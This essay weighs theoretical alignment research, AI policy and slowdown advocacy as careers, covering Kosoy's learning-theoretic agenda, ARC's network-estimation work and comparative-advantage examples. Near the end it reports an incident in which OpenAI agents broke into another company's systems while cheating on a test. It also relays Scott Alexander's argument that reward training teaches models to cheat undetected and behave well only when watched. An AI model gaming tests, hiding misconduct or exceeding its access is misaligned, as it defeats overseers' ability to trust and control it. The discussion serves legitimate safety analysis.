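# Theory, policy or slowing AI down: how an AI alignment researcher might choose

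## The choice between theory, policy and slowing AI down

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Some people who work on it think that a failure could cause human extinction or a catastrophe on that scale. People who want to lower the risk can choose between several quite different jobs. Some do mathematics, hoping to define exactly what an aligned system is. Some work on laws and standards for the companies that build AI, and others want those companies to build more slowly or stop for a while.

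A researcher with a doctorate in mathematics who has come to think that advanced AI may be catastrophic has to decide for herself what work to do about it. She can change direction once or twice in her career, but she can't use the same years both to become good at learning theory and to find out how a legislature works. She has poor information about which kind of work will matter, and not much better information about which she would be good at.

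### Why people think alignment is unsolved

Current AI systems mostly do roughly what users ask, but Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher who works on the mathematical theory of safe AI, gave two reasons for worry in an interview with Will Petillo. The first is that human values are the detailed product of an accidental evolutionary history, and most goals that a mind could have are very different from them. The second, which she credits to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, is that capability is easier to produce than human values. Any process that selects hard enough for success in an open-ended world, even one as crude as evolution, will eventually produce capable agents, but nothing comparable makes those agents care about what humans care about.

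Kosoy grants that training on human-written text helps. But she thinks the world will need AI systems strong enough to defend it against dangerous ones, and that the defensive systems would have to model the world and plan at a level no human example covers. Nobody knows whether good behaviour learned from human examples would persist at that level.

A reader may doubt these arguments from first principles. A more modest reason to call the problem unsolved is that nobody can show it has been solved. In other dangerous industries, engineers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The American nuclear regulator, for example, wants the designers of a new reactor to show a theoretical frequency of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year, and it publishes guidance on the methods and assumptions they may use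 to calculate it. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* argues that no one can currently write such a case for a sufficiently advanced AI system, because there is no mature science of AI to support it in the way nuclear physics supports the case for a reactor. This leaves open whether advanced AI would be dangerous.

Any solution also has to be usable, since an algorithm that does nothing is perfectly safe but protects nobody. According to *AI safety technical research*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, a safe system must stay competitive with less safe ones, and the method for making it safe must keep working as systems improve.

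### Theory and experiment

Theory here means mathematical and conceptual research on what aligned systems are and when researchers can show that they are safe. According to 80,000 Hours, many theorists spend much of their time proving theorems or developing new mathematical frameworks, often about systems that do not exist yet. Theorists commonly pick a property that a safe learning algorithm should have, state it exactly, and then look for an algorithm with that property or a way to check whether a given system has it.

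Kosoy's own work gives an idea of how small a single step is. When she spoke to Petillo, she was close to publishing a paper on "imprecise linear bandits". A bandit problem is about the simplest kind of learning by trial: an agent repeatedly chooses among options, sees a payoff each time, and has to find the good options without wasting too many tries. Her paper treats a version in which the agent's world is too complicated for it to describe fully, and gives bounds on how much data an algorithm needs to learn particular things. This is a long way from a safe superhuman machine. She sees it as a very simple special case of a general theory of agents, meaning systems (humans included) that have goals, learn models of the world and use them to plan.

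Success would be a rigorous definition of an aligned agent and an algorithm that provably meets it. Kosoy would also accept a proof that rests on well-supported conjectures, which is roughly how cryptographers argue that a code is secure. Even then, the people who build AI would have to use the result. A theorist could prove correct and interesting things for twenty years without affecting any system in use.

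Experimental alignment research is a different job from theoretical research, although both are called technical AI safety. The experimenter works with existing models and spends most of her week on programming and machine-learning engineering. She might design and run a test for a dangerous ability, trace how a network arrives at an answer, or try out a training method meant to remove an unwanted behaviour. She succeeds if she finds and fixes a flaw in time, or if other engineers adopt a technique she developed. 80,000 Hours describes theory and experiment as two ends of a spectrum, and many people work in between.

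Basic research can be experimental as well as theoretical. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* counts Kosoy's programme as basic, but it also counts scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers found by measuring how models improve as they grow. It classes methods such as training a model on human ratings of its answers as applied. So a mathematician who likes fundamental questions could find some of them in experimental work.

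### Policy work and slowdown

Policy work is research, drafting and advocacy aimed at the laws, standards and agreements that govern AI. Someone who does it may spend a week reading a bill clause by clause, writing a memo for a legislator's staff, and asking engineers whether anyone could run the test the bill requires. Technical knowledge matters more than an outsider might expect. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have called for developers to make a "positive safety determination" that ruled out hazardous capabilities, but it gave little indication of what a hazardous capability was. Someone trained only in law will struggle to write that definition.

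Policy aims range from modest to far-reaching. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued for transparency laws, export controls on chips and compulsory disclosures about how models behave, and cites California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as early templates, according to Quartz. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that by November 2026 he had also proposed a federal law requiring companies to assess risks before every new training run and before release. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that was too dangerous. A policy worker succeeds fully if companies obey such a law and it stops a dangerous system, but a disclosure rule in a single state is also a partial success.

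A slowdown is any deliberate delay in developing more capable AI, from one company's pause to an international halt. In the same month, for example, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model (the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities) by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted a higher standard of safety before it trained the next generation. Dozens of engineers moved from capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, to safety, monitoring and compliance teams. Smaller-scale internal research continued, so Anthropic will make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it, according to Amodei.

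At the other extreme, an October 2023 proposal listed among Conjecture's *Latest Articles* would create a multinational consortium as the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else.

Much of the work of slowing AI down is policy work, because a moratorium is a law or treaty that someone has to draft and win votes for. Some advocates organise protests or argue for delay from inside AI companies. Others do technical work, because enforcing a limit on AI progress requires a way to measure it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published figures for how the perplexity of its base models has changed over time, and has suggested this as a measure for pacing progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better.

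Work to slow AI down overlaps heavily with policy work, but the aims can differ. A policy worker may want audits and disclosure while development continues at full speed. An advocate of slowdown succeeds if a dangerous system arrives later than it otherwise would have and somebody uses the extra time well.

### What one person adds

Comparing these careers requires a few terms from economics and decision theory. The next few paragraphs use invented numbers to illustrate the arithmetic.

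The marginal value of a line of work is the good that one more person would do in it, given the people already there. Suppose ten researchers on a problem settle twenty questions a year between them, and an eleventh would raise the total to twenty-one. The average is two questions per researcher, but the eleventh would add only one, and she should use that figure when deciding whether to join. So a problem can be extremely important and still be a poor choice for the next researcher.

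To compare gambles by expected value, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose a theory project has a 2 per cent chance of a result worth 100 units and otherwise yields nothing, so its expected value is 0.02 × 100 = 2. A policy campaign with a 50 per cent chance of a result worth 3 units has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The theory project has the higher expected value even though it will almost certainly fail. But if its chance of success is 1 per cent, its expected value drops to 1, below the campaign's. This makes the method awkward to use, since it is hard to see how anyone could tell a 1 per cent chance from a 2 per cent chance for research of this kind.

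Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person does something and what would happen if she did something else. Imagine that our mathematician joins a policy institute and writes four useful briefings a year. Had she said no, the institute would have hired the runner-up, who would have written three. Her impact in the post is one briefing, plus whatever the runner-up now achieves elsewhere, minus whatever the mathematician would have achieved in other work. In theory, there is sometimes no runner-up. Kosoy, for example, began her research unpaid in her free time. But it is much harder to judge whether somebody else would have proved the same theorems a few years later.

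People often confuse what the field needs most with what a particular researcher should do, which also depends on that person's skills. Even if the field were shortest of policy people, a mathematician who writes poor memos might do more good by proving theorems. Similarly, a mathematician with a rare gift for persuading ministers might do better to leave theory, even if it were the most neglected area.

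80,000 Hours thinks that someone's impact in technical roles depends mainly on personal fit, meaning how productive they would be in a job compared with the others likely to take it. This claim is about technical research roles, so applying it to a choice between mathematics and politics requires further argument. The field's needs still matter to the mathematician, because they determine how much a given amount of skill is worth in each area. A funder who can hire anyone may be able to consider only those needs, but she also has to consider her own fit.

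### From a theoretical field to calls for a pause

The field began with theory, when there were no powerful AI systems to experiment on. By Kosoy's account, Eliezer Yudkowsky started writing about the dangers of AI in 2000, and MIRI, where he was at first the only member, spent most of its existence looking for a mathematical foundation for safe AI. Much of that effort came before the rise of deep learning, the neural-network methods behind today's systems. Later, applied and experimental work grew quickly because companies needed models safe enough to sell and governments wanted tests they could apply at once. MIRI eventually turned to outreach and policy because its leaders thought too little time remained for theory. By 2026, heads of AI companies also wanted a slowdown. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) reported that in September Amodei called on AI developers,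 including his own firm, to slow their work.

AI progress in late 2026 was very fast. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI models had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that dates from 1859. He had developed the proof with Claude, which he said often outpaced him. It ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib organisations certified it within a day, and the Fields medallist James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood it. Mowshowitz recorded in *AI #196* that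 within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, and added that they might not. A mathematician who chooses theory now has to ask how much of her work AI will soon do.

Kosoy told Petillo that if policy work succeeds in delaying the dangerous kind of AI, it is "only buying us time", and that theoretical foundations are the most important thing to work on in whatever time there is. She said her own skills are in mathematics, not policy.

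## The case for working on theory

When Kosoy told Petillo that delay only buys time, she was giving one step of a longer argument, and the rest of it is scattered through the interview. They spoke some time between 9 November 2023, when Kosoy posted a reading list that she mentions to him, and 10 May 2024, when she released the bandit paper she was then finishing. Put in order, the argument has six premises:

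1. Policy that delays dangerous AI only buys time, so somebody needs something worth doing with that time.
2. Nobody can safely extrapolate from experiments on existing systems without a theory, because behaviour may change abruptly outside the range that anyone has measured.
3. Trial and error stops working once a single error is a global catastrophe.
4. In AI alignment, theory lags behind experiment, so extra effort should go into theory.
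5. Kosoy's own skills are in mathematics.
6. Dangerous AI is probably still several decades away.

The premise about her skills means this argument applies to Kosoy in particular, and the forecast of several decades looks much shakier after the progress of 2026. The general case rests mostly on the claims about extrapolation and about trial and error, but these show only that experiments are not enough. Kosoy also needs theory to have a fair chance of success, and she argues for this separately. A physicist with no data on a phenomenon is stuck, but algorithms are mathematical objects, so a mathematician can study one that nobody has built. Kosoy thinks physics and the other sciences may already supply the facts about the world that the mathematics needs.

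Kosoy explains the point about extrapolation by comparing AI with climate change. Climate scientists know why carbon dioxide warms the planet, so they can forecast conditions that nobody has seen, though only within wide margins. AI researchers are more like people who have a graph of carbon dioxide against temperature and no idea why the two rise together. The trend may continue, it may break just beyond the last measurement, or companies may switch to a different kind of algorithm and make the graph irrelevant. She hopes that a theory would also settle whether advanced AI is dangerous at all, and she allows that the answer could be reassuring.

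*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives an example of a prediction that failed in new conditions. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear bomb, expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The example is awkward for Kosoy, though, because the designers had nuclear physics, which is about as good a theory as anyone has had of a dangerous technology. They went wrong because they treated one isotope of lithium in the fuel as nearly inert. A theory is only as reliable as its assumptions, and a bad assumption in a proof about AI might be just as easy to miss.

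### What the learning-theoretic agenda tries to prove

Kosoy calls her programme the learning-theoretic agenda, after the branch of mathematics that studies when an algorithm can learn from data and how much data it needs. She told Petillo that it starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect agent. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the world works. It gives each one an initial weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so shorter programs count for more, a precise form of Occam's razor. AIXI discards the hypotheses that conflict with its observations and picks the actions with the highest expected reward according to those that remain.

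No computer could run AIXI, because some of the programs it would have to run never finish, and no algorithm can identify all of those in advance. AIXI also assumes that the outside world is simpler than the agent, which is false if the world contains other agents just as complicated. It would also be extremely unsafe, because it would pursue whatever reward somebody gave it, and choosing a safe reward is the original problem. Kosoy wants to fix these faults until she has a model of an agent that could exist and that she can prove something useful about.

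Infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's best-known repair, is for worlds that are too complicated for the agent to describe. An ordinary Bayesian agent spreads its belief over complete descriptions of the world, and the usual guarantees hold only if one of them is true. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent rates each plan by the worst average result that the open part allows. In an invented example, an agent knows only that a machine pays out 10 units on between 30 and 70 per cent of tries. It values a try at 0.3 × 10 = 3 units, so it would rather have a certain 4. If it later learns that the machine pays out at least half the time, the value rises to 5 and the agent prefers to play.

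Kosoy applies this to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. One box holds $1,000. A second box holds $1 million if a reliable predictor called Omega expected the player to take only that box; otherwise it is empty. The contents are fixed before the player chooses, so taking both boxes seems to yield $1,000 more, yet players who take only the second box end up with more money. An agent can't simulate Omega, because Omega is simulating the agent, so the agent can't have a complete description of this world. Kosoy says she has shown that infra-Bayesian agents behave optimally in problems like this one. An AI system faces a milder version of the same difficulty when it deals with people or other AI systems that predict its behaviour.

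Many of the theorems are regret bounds. Regret is the gap between what an agent earned and what the best available strategy would have earned, and a bound guarantees that this gap stays below a certain size. For example, if total regret after T tries is at most 10√T, the average loss per try is at most 1 unit after 100 tries and at most 0.1 after 10,000. No set of experiments can provide this guarantee, because it holds in every world the theorem's assumptions allow, including those nobody has tested.

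Low regret means that an agent pursues its goals well, even if those goals are bad. Kosoy's overview *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) also describes a proposal for choosing the AI's goals, called Physicalist Superimitation. The AI would treat a person as a computation that the universe is running. It would work out which computations are running and which of those are agents, then use causal relationships to identify which agent is its user. Then it would infer what the user values and act on that. Earlier methods infer a person's goals from behaviour alone, and the simpler ones assume that people plan perfectly with perfect knowledge. Kosoy models people as learners who make mistakes, and her AI would also take account of thoughts that never show in behaviour. She calls the proposal semi-formal.

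### From a proof to a working system

The proofs Kosoy hopes for might rest on conjectures, as proofs in cryptography do. For some encryption schemes, cryptographers can prove that anyone able to break the scheme could also factor large numbers quickly. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but many people have looked for a fast method and failed. The proof reduces doubt about the scheme to doubt about one short statement, which outsiders can try to disprove. Arguments over whether an AI design is safe don't reduce to such a statement, and Kosoy told Petillo that they come down to philosophical hand-waving.

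The comparison with factoring is imperfect. People are confident that factoring is hard because decades of attempts to do it quickly have failed, and those attempts did no harm. A conjecture about how superhuman agents learn might not get a comparable test before somebody relied on it.

Kosoy sees three ways the mathematics could be applied to real systems. Somebody might develop a theory of deep learning, or at least strong conjectures about it, which she could combine with her theory of agents to assess systems like today's. Or the theory might lead to new algorithms that mathematicians understand from the start and that replace deep learning. If neither happens, engineers might build a practical system by analogy with an idealised one that has a proof. They did something similar with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates how good each action is, by modelling it on an older,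 simpler algorithm for which mathematical theory exists.

The precedent makes imitation the most believable of these options, but imitation gives the least assurance because the proof is about a different algorithm. A replacement for deep learning would give much more assurance, but it would have to compete with a technology on which companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A theory of deep learning would be the most useful for existing systems, and Kosoy is largely waiting for others to find it.

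### Results in 2025 and 2026

Kosoy leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). She announced two papers in 2025, and by May 2026 she had announced no newer one on LessWrong, the forum where she posts her work. The more general paper, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), extends the theory of regret to agents whose hypotheses leave part of the world unspecified.

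Its main tool is a number called the decision-estimation coefficient. The agent has a best guess about the world and chooses how often to try each action. An imaginary opponent then chooses the real world, which must be one where those actions produce almost the results the agent expects. The coefficient is the largest loss the opponent can inflict. If it is small, any world in which the agent does badly will soon produce surprising results, and the agent can correct itself. In one version in the paper, a world that differs from the guess by twice the permitted amount still counts, at half weight, so the bounds also cover worlds that are not very close to the guess.

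This is much more general than the bandit problem Kosoy described to Petillo, but it still concerns learning and doesn't address alignment itself. The group is also tiny. Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* lists a team of two, Kosoy and Alex Appel, who spent about $400,000 in a year. The proposal sought money to hire a third researcher but raised none.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, starts from neural networks instead of ideal agents. Engineers usually learn how a network behaves on average by running it on many inputs, but this works badly for rare failures. Suppose a system does something disastrous on one input in a billion. A test on a million random inputs has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching it. ARC would like to calculate the probability of such a failure from the network's weights, without running the network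 on any inputs.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, did something like this for a simple kind of network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Their algorithm starts with the distribution of possible inputs, here a bell curve, and follows it through the network layer by layer. It can't track the whole distribution, so it keeps only the average value at each neuron, how the neurons vary together and, when there is enough computing power, further terms that measure how far the distribution has drifted from a bell curve.

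They proved that this beats sampling on wide networks. For a network of fixed depth with n neurons in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of order ε². Their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², which is n times faster, provided the target error is small enough. The proof covers only networks with polynomial activation functions (the function each neuron applies to its input), but the experiments used ReLU, which is far more common in practice. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithms did better than sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage grew as the event became rarer, as ARC had hoped.

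The networks had random weights, however, and were untrained. Training gives a network structure, so a summary that works on a random network may fail on a trained one. The error may also grow with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that it is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width and K is how many orders of terms the algorithm tracks. L/n is small for the networks in the experiment, at 4/256, or 1/64, but the bound would be useless for a network as deep as it is wide. The method also needs an exact description of the inputs, which is possible for a board game but not for everything users might type into a chatbot. In one small application, the team used their estimates to train a network to imitate a random one of a different width.

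Notices on Matt Dellago's LessWrong page give an idea of how many other people do this work. They include the launch of AIXI Labs, which will study AIXI and related mathematics, a London programme called Principia that was hiring two or three fellows to work on theories of how networks generalise, and a 2026 conference on agent foundations for about 35 people. That fits Kosoy's claim that theory lags behind, but it doesn't follow that the next researcher should join, since a field may be small because people overlooked it or because they judged that it wouldn't work. An unfunded bid fits either explanation. It also complicates Kosoy's view that the main shortage is people, since a well-qualified newcomer may find that nobody can pay them.

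### The record of theory before capable models

Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argues that the alignment field has already tried theory and got very little from it. Her essay is mainly an argument against a moratorium. She expects a realistic pause to exempt some countries, so research would move to places with looser rules, and to exempt hardware, so chips would keep improving and AI would leap forward once the pause ended. She fears that the machinery needed to enforce a worldwide pause could lead to permanent tyranny. She also thinks a pause would be bad for alignment research, because researchers need to try ideas on capable models and correct what goes wrong.

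As evidence, Belrose cites the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. She sees those years as a kind of pause, which researchers spent on theory, philosophical argument and an occasional toy experiment. She writes that MIRI has since admitted that its efforts failed, and that Stuart Russell's work on "assistance games", in which a machine must learn what a human wants while helping to achieve it, turned out to have little to do with deep learning. She thinks some of the theory did harm by convincing people that AI systems would rigidly maximise a fixed goal. The progress she admires came later, with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.

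Theory's record is poor, but only a small number of people were working on it, and nobody had stated their question precisely. MIRI relied heavily on models from proof theory, while Kosoy uses learning theory, which is already the mathematics of machine learning. People can also fail at a hard problem even when they take the right kind of approach.

Belrose's history counts most against theory that nobody can check, and theorists no longer have to work that way. In 2023 she worried that a pause would leave researchers with nothing stronger than GPT-4, which she thought was already about as aligned as it could be. In late 2026 they have far more capable models, some of which misbehave in ways that need explaining. Kosoy told Petillo that theorists and experimenters should supply each other with questions. But she admitted that this hardly happened in her own work or MIRI's, so Belrose's criticism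 does apply to her on this point. She said she had plans for an experimental group but hadn't got around to it.

They also disagree about how much is left to explain. Critics often complain that RLHF teaches a model to play a pleasant character without giving it matching goals. Belrose replied that internalising a goal just means continuing to pursue it in new situations, so the question is how networks generalise, and researchers already know a fair amount about that. Kosoy asks nearly the same question about systems trained on human examples, and thinks nobody has the answer.

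*You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper, is closer to Kosoy on this. It argues that most alignment techniques work by shaping the training data, that the data shapes structures inside the model, and that those structures determine how the model behaves in new cases. It concludes that alignment needs a science of the whole process. The paper also considers that alignment may not need such a science, or that nobody will manage to produce one. The second possibility should worry a theorist more than MIRI's failures.

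### Fixing faults as they appear

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, in *AI Alignment is the Default*, doubts that anyone needs a deep theory of alignment. He is responding to AI 2040, a plan to slow AI development worldwide once systems are very capable and to use those systems for alignment research. Decker compares alignment to aviation safety. Nobody has a grand theory of why aircraft crash. When metal fatigue brings one down, regulators require engine inspections and the industry moves on to the next problem. Engineers also test in advance, build in redundancy and watch for warning signs, so they don't have to wait for a crash. Decker thinks the people who theorised about AI in the 2000s were doing something like working on the safety of flying saucers, because they imagined a program written by hand and did not foresee machine learning.

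A reader commented on the essay that researchers under AI 2040 would study real, capable systems, so the flying saucers are irrelevant. This reply is a better defense of the plan than of Kosoy, who does want to reason about systems that don't exist yet.

Aviation also relies on theory more than Decker suggests. An inspection schedule for metal fatigue is useful because engineers know roughly how fast a crack grows under repeated load. They can also calculate the forces on a new wing before anyone flies it. They do patch individual faults, but they understand the underlying physics well enough to know which faults to expect. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* argues that AI lacks this background theory. Investigators can also study the wreckage after an air crash, whereas Kosoy worries about an error that would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

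Decker could answer that things are going well so far. The blogger agarriga argues this most directly in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, describing today's models as "really nice and somewhat naive". Based on research on language models, agarriga is fairly but not fully convinced that AI that does what people intend "is basically happening".

In Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker in Hell*, Scott Alexander explains why an AI's good behaviour so far might be weak evidence of how it will behave later. He imagines Decker as the slave of slow-witted demons who beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. Decker soon stops doing either. The demons conclude that their method works, and decide to make a million copies of him with superhuman strength. But the beatings have only taught him what happens when he disobeys and the demons can punish him. They have no bearing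 on what he will do when the demons can't. Aircraft don't pose this problem, because metal fatigue doesn't depend on whether anyone is watching.

Alexander thinks that the way current models are trained can create such a difference. Companies reward a model for success, sometimes on tasks it cannot complete honestly, and penalise it when they catch it cheating. Under those rules, a model gets the most reward by cheating undetected. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI agents that had already gone through ordinary alignment training broke into another company's systems while trying to cheat on a test. He also cautions that some research suggests such misbehaviour doesn't immediately spread beyond settings like the ones that produced it, and that companies can fix the particular fault.

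His argument shows how patching could fail, but it gives no reason to expect mathematics to succeed. An experimenter who learned to read a model's intentions from its internal workings would also be dealing with hidden faults, and might succeed sooner than a theorist.

The dispute over trial and error depends on whether dangerous behaviour will appear early, in a mild form. Belrose expects it to, because she thinks AI improves gradually. A network's performance improves smoothly as developers add computing power, and she cites a re-analysis in which apparently sudden new abilities proved gradual when measured better. If each generation is only slightly stronger than the last, researchers can use systems they have tested to help align the next generation. She thinks almost all of the catastrophic risk from misalignment comes from scenarios where AI advances too fast for this.

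If she is right about that, the case for theory is much less urgent. But a system's behaviour can change abruptly even if its capabilities improve smoothly. Alexander's prisoner, for example, could grow one per cent stronger each week and not rebel until the first day he expected to win.

### Theory and the systems people build

A different complaint is that this kind of theory, however correct, has nothing to do with deep learning. Kosoy concedes much of this. She told Petillo that she hasn't focused on deep learning because nobody understands it mathematically. Researchers have proved that learning from arbitrary data is intractable, so no method, including the one used to train neural networks, could reliably find the right model, even when the network can represent it. Yet in practice networks learn text, images and sound very well, so the real world must have some general property that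 makes it learnable. Nobody has written down what that property is. Kosoy guesses that it has to do with the world consisting of parts and of processes that run at different scales.

*Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* defends basic science, but it describes agent foundations, the wider field that includes Kosoy's agenda, as disconnected from present-day applications and largely opaque to applied scientists. The essay calls for people to translate the field's work.

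Kosoy gives several reasons for keeping her theory general. The algorithms that produce dangerous AI may not be the ones in use now, and a theorist who had tied her work to one design would then have to start again. That reason was stronger when she expected to have decades to work. She also wants the theory to cover humans, because an AI that learns people's values needs a model of those people, which a theory of neural networks alone would not provide. Finally, she thinks the meaning of "aligned" is a question about agents in general, which the details of a particular architecture won't answer.

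Kosoy hasn't ignored the gap either. One of the three main subjects she lists for CORAL is a theory of how learning algorithms exploit the fact that regularities in the world are built from simpler ones. She hopes it will explain why deep learning generalises as it does, or else produce competitive algorithms with guarantees, but it has done neither yet.

The complaint is much weaker against other kinds of theory. ARC's theorem is about neural networks, though only random ones. Singular learning theory studies how the geometry of a network's possible weights affects what it learns, and Kosoy herself named it as an area where theorists already work closely with experimenters. A mathematician could accept all of Kosoy's reasons for doing theory and still start from networks, where mistakes would show up sooner.

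## Comparative advantage and how to tell what yours is

Someone can accept the whole case for theory and still not be the right person to work on it. Kosoy's argument relies partly on her skill in mathematics, and plenty of people with similar training could give the same reason. The strength of that reason depends on who else is available and what they will do.

A person's comparative advantage is the role she should take when a group divides up roles to get the largest total result. The idea goes back to the economist David Ricardo's 1817 book *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. Ricardo imagined two men who both make shoes and hats, one of them a third better at shoes and a fifth better at hats. He concluded that both gain if the better worker makes only shoes and the other makes only hats.

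Being good at something means being better at it than people in general, while personal fit compares a person with the others who might apply for the same job. A mathematician with a doctorate is better at mathematics than nearly everyone alive, but so are most of the people who might apply for a job in alignment theory. Her personal fit for that job is her long-run productivity in it divided by the average for those potential applicants.

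Personal fit still leaves out how much the job matters. *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* (Benjamin Todd, 80,000 Hours, August 2018) uses "single-player advantage" for the job in which someone would do the most good if she ignored any chance to coordinate with other people. The good she would do in a job is roughly what an average candidate would achieve in it multiplied by her personal fit.

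### An example with three people

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen can each work on theory, policy or slowing AI down. The invented numbers below show how many units of good each person would do per year in each area.

| | Theory | Policy | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Ben | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Chen | 1 | 4 | 3 |

A second person in any role adds nothing. In the best arrangement, Ana does theory, Ben does policy and Chen works on a slowdown, for a total of 5 + 5 + 3 = 13. Ana does theory even though she is the best of the three at policy and would do more good there if she were choosing alone. If she did policy, Ben and Chen would have to cover the other two roles, and the group could produce at most 6 + 1 + 3 = 10. Ana gives up only 1 unit by doing theory instead of policy, whereas Ben would give up 4 and Chen 3.

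All this depends on the limit of one place per role. If policy could take all three people with no fall in value, they should all do policy, for a total of 6 + 5 + 4 = 15. Each could then pick the highest number in their own row and ignore the other rows.

Ana's personal fit for theory is 5, because Ben and Chen would average 1 unit in theory work. Her fit for policy is about 1.3, because they would average 4.5 in policy. So her single-player advantage is in policy, while her personal fit and comparative advantage are both in theory.

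The job that fits you best isn't always the one where you have a comparative advantage. In an example from 80,000 Hours, Carlie would produce 2 units in research and 7 in outreach, and Dave would produce 1 and 4. Again there is one useful place in each role. Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, for a total of 8 rather than 6 the other way round. Dave should do research even though it fits him worse, as he is 50 per cent as productive as Carlie in research and 57 per cent as productive in outreach.

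Ricardo's rule would put Carlie in research instead, because she beats Dave by 100 per cent there and by only 75 per cent in outreach. But Ricardo's workers can make as many hats and shoes as they like and trade them, while Carlie and Dave have one place each and their results simply add up. The right comparison is therefore in units. Carlie would give up 5 by leaving outreach and Dave would give up 3, so the total is higher if she does outreach and he does research.

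Percentages matter again if the two kinds of work multiply each other's value, as strong complements do. 80,000 Hours also considers this case and still puts Carlie in outreach, by 7 to 6, but it lowers Dave's outreach score from 4 to 3. With the original score the answer flips, because Carlie in research and Dave in outreach give 2 × 4 = 8, while the reverse assignment gives 7 × 1 = 7.

To work out her comparative advantage, a person needs to know how good everyone is at each kind of work and how the different kinds combine. Theory and policy are probably complements to some degree, since a law that requires evidence of safety achieves more if researchers know how to produce that evidence. Ana's answer happens to be the same even if the three results multiply, because the best arrangement gives 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 and the best one with Ana in policy gives only 18.

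### When comparative advantage matters

80,000 Hours says comparative advantage is likely to differ from single-player advantage when roles have diminishing returns or are complements, people respond to one another's choices, and the group's skills are a poor match for its needs. It presents this analysis as research notes and says it is quite uncertain about many of the findings.

Diminishing returns are common because groups fill their most valuable roles first. A research group that can hire three people may want an economist, a biologist and a psychologist before it wants a second economist. In a large population, one more person hardly changes the value of filling the next role, so comparative advantage may matter less than in a small team. Alignment theory is still small enough that one person joining can change what the next one should do.

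Complements can have the same effect even without diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours imagines 30 people like Carlie, who could each produce 3 units in direct work or earn $4 to donate, and 30 like Dave, who could each produce 1 unit or earn $2. Each direct worker costs $2. If all the Daves earn money, they can pay for all the Carlies to do direct work, which produces 90 units. If 20 Carlies earn money instead, they can pay for the other 40 people, who produce only 60 units. So the Daves should earn the money, even though each Carlie could earn twice as much.

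When a group's skills don't match its needs, some people can't do the jobs that suit them best. If a group needs equal numbers of researchers and operations staff, and its members' talents divide the same way, everyone can do what suits them. But if 70 per cent are best suited to research, some of them should probably work in operations.

The hardest condition to meet is that people respond to one another. In a market, scarce work pays better, so more people do it. Nobody pays theorists or campaigners in proportion to the good they do, so they have to coordinate through word of mouth, surveys and the decisions of hiring managers. This works only if people hear what the group needs, are willing to act on it, and roughly agree about what is best. People who worry about AI often disagree about what is best. Belrose thinks a moratorium would backfire, so she is unlikely to fill an empty place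 in a campaign for one, even if she would be good at it.

### If Ben and Chen will not move

Suppose Ben and Chen have both gone into policy, where each would do the most good alone, and neither will leave. Ben has the only useful place there, so together they produce 5 units. Ana would add nothing in policy, 2 units in slowdown work and 5 in theory. She should still do theory, which brings the total to 10, even though the slowdown place stays empty.

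If Ben instead insists on doing theory and Chen on slowdown work, Ana's best choice changes, even though her abilities don't. Ben is bad at theory, but suppose he has the only grant for it. Ana would then add nothing in theory and 6 units in policy, so she should do policy, and the group produces 1 + 6 + 3 = 10. Even if the funder gave her Ben's grant, she would improve the theory by only 4 units.

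Ana usually has to choose before she knows what the others will do. Suppose the theory place will stay open for her, but somebody else may take the policy place first. Theory is worth 5 units, and policy is worth 6 if the place is still open and nothing if it isn't. She should choose policy only if the chance that somebody else takes it is below 1 in 6.

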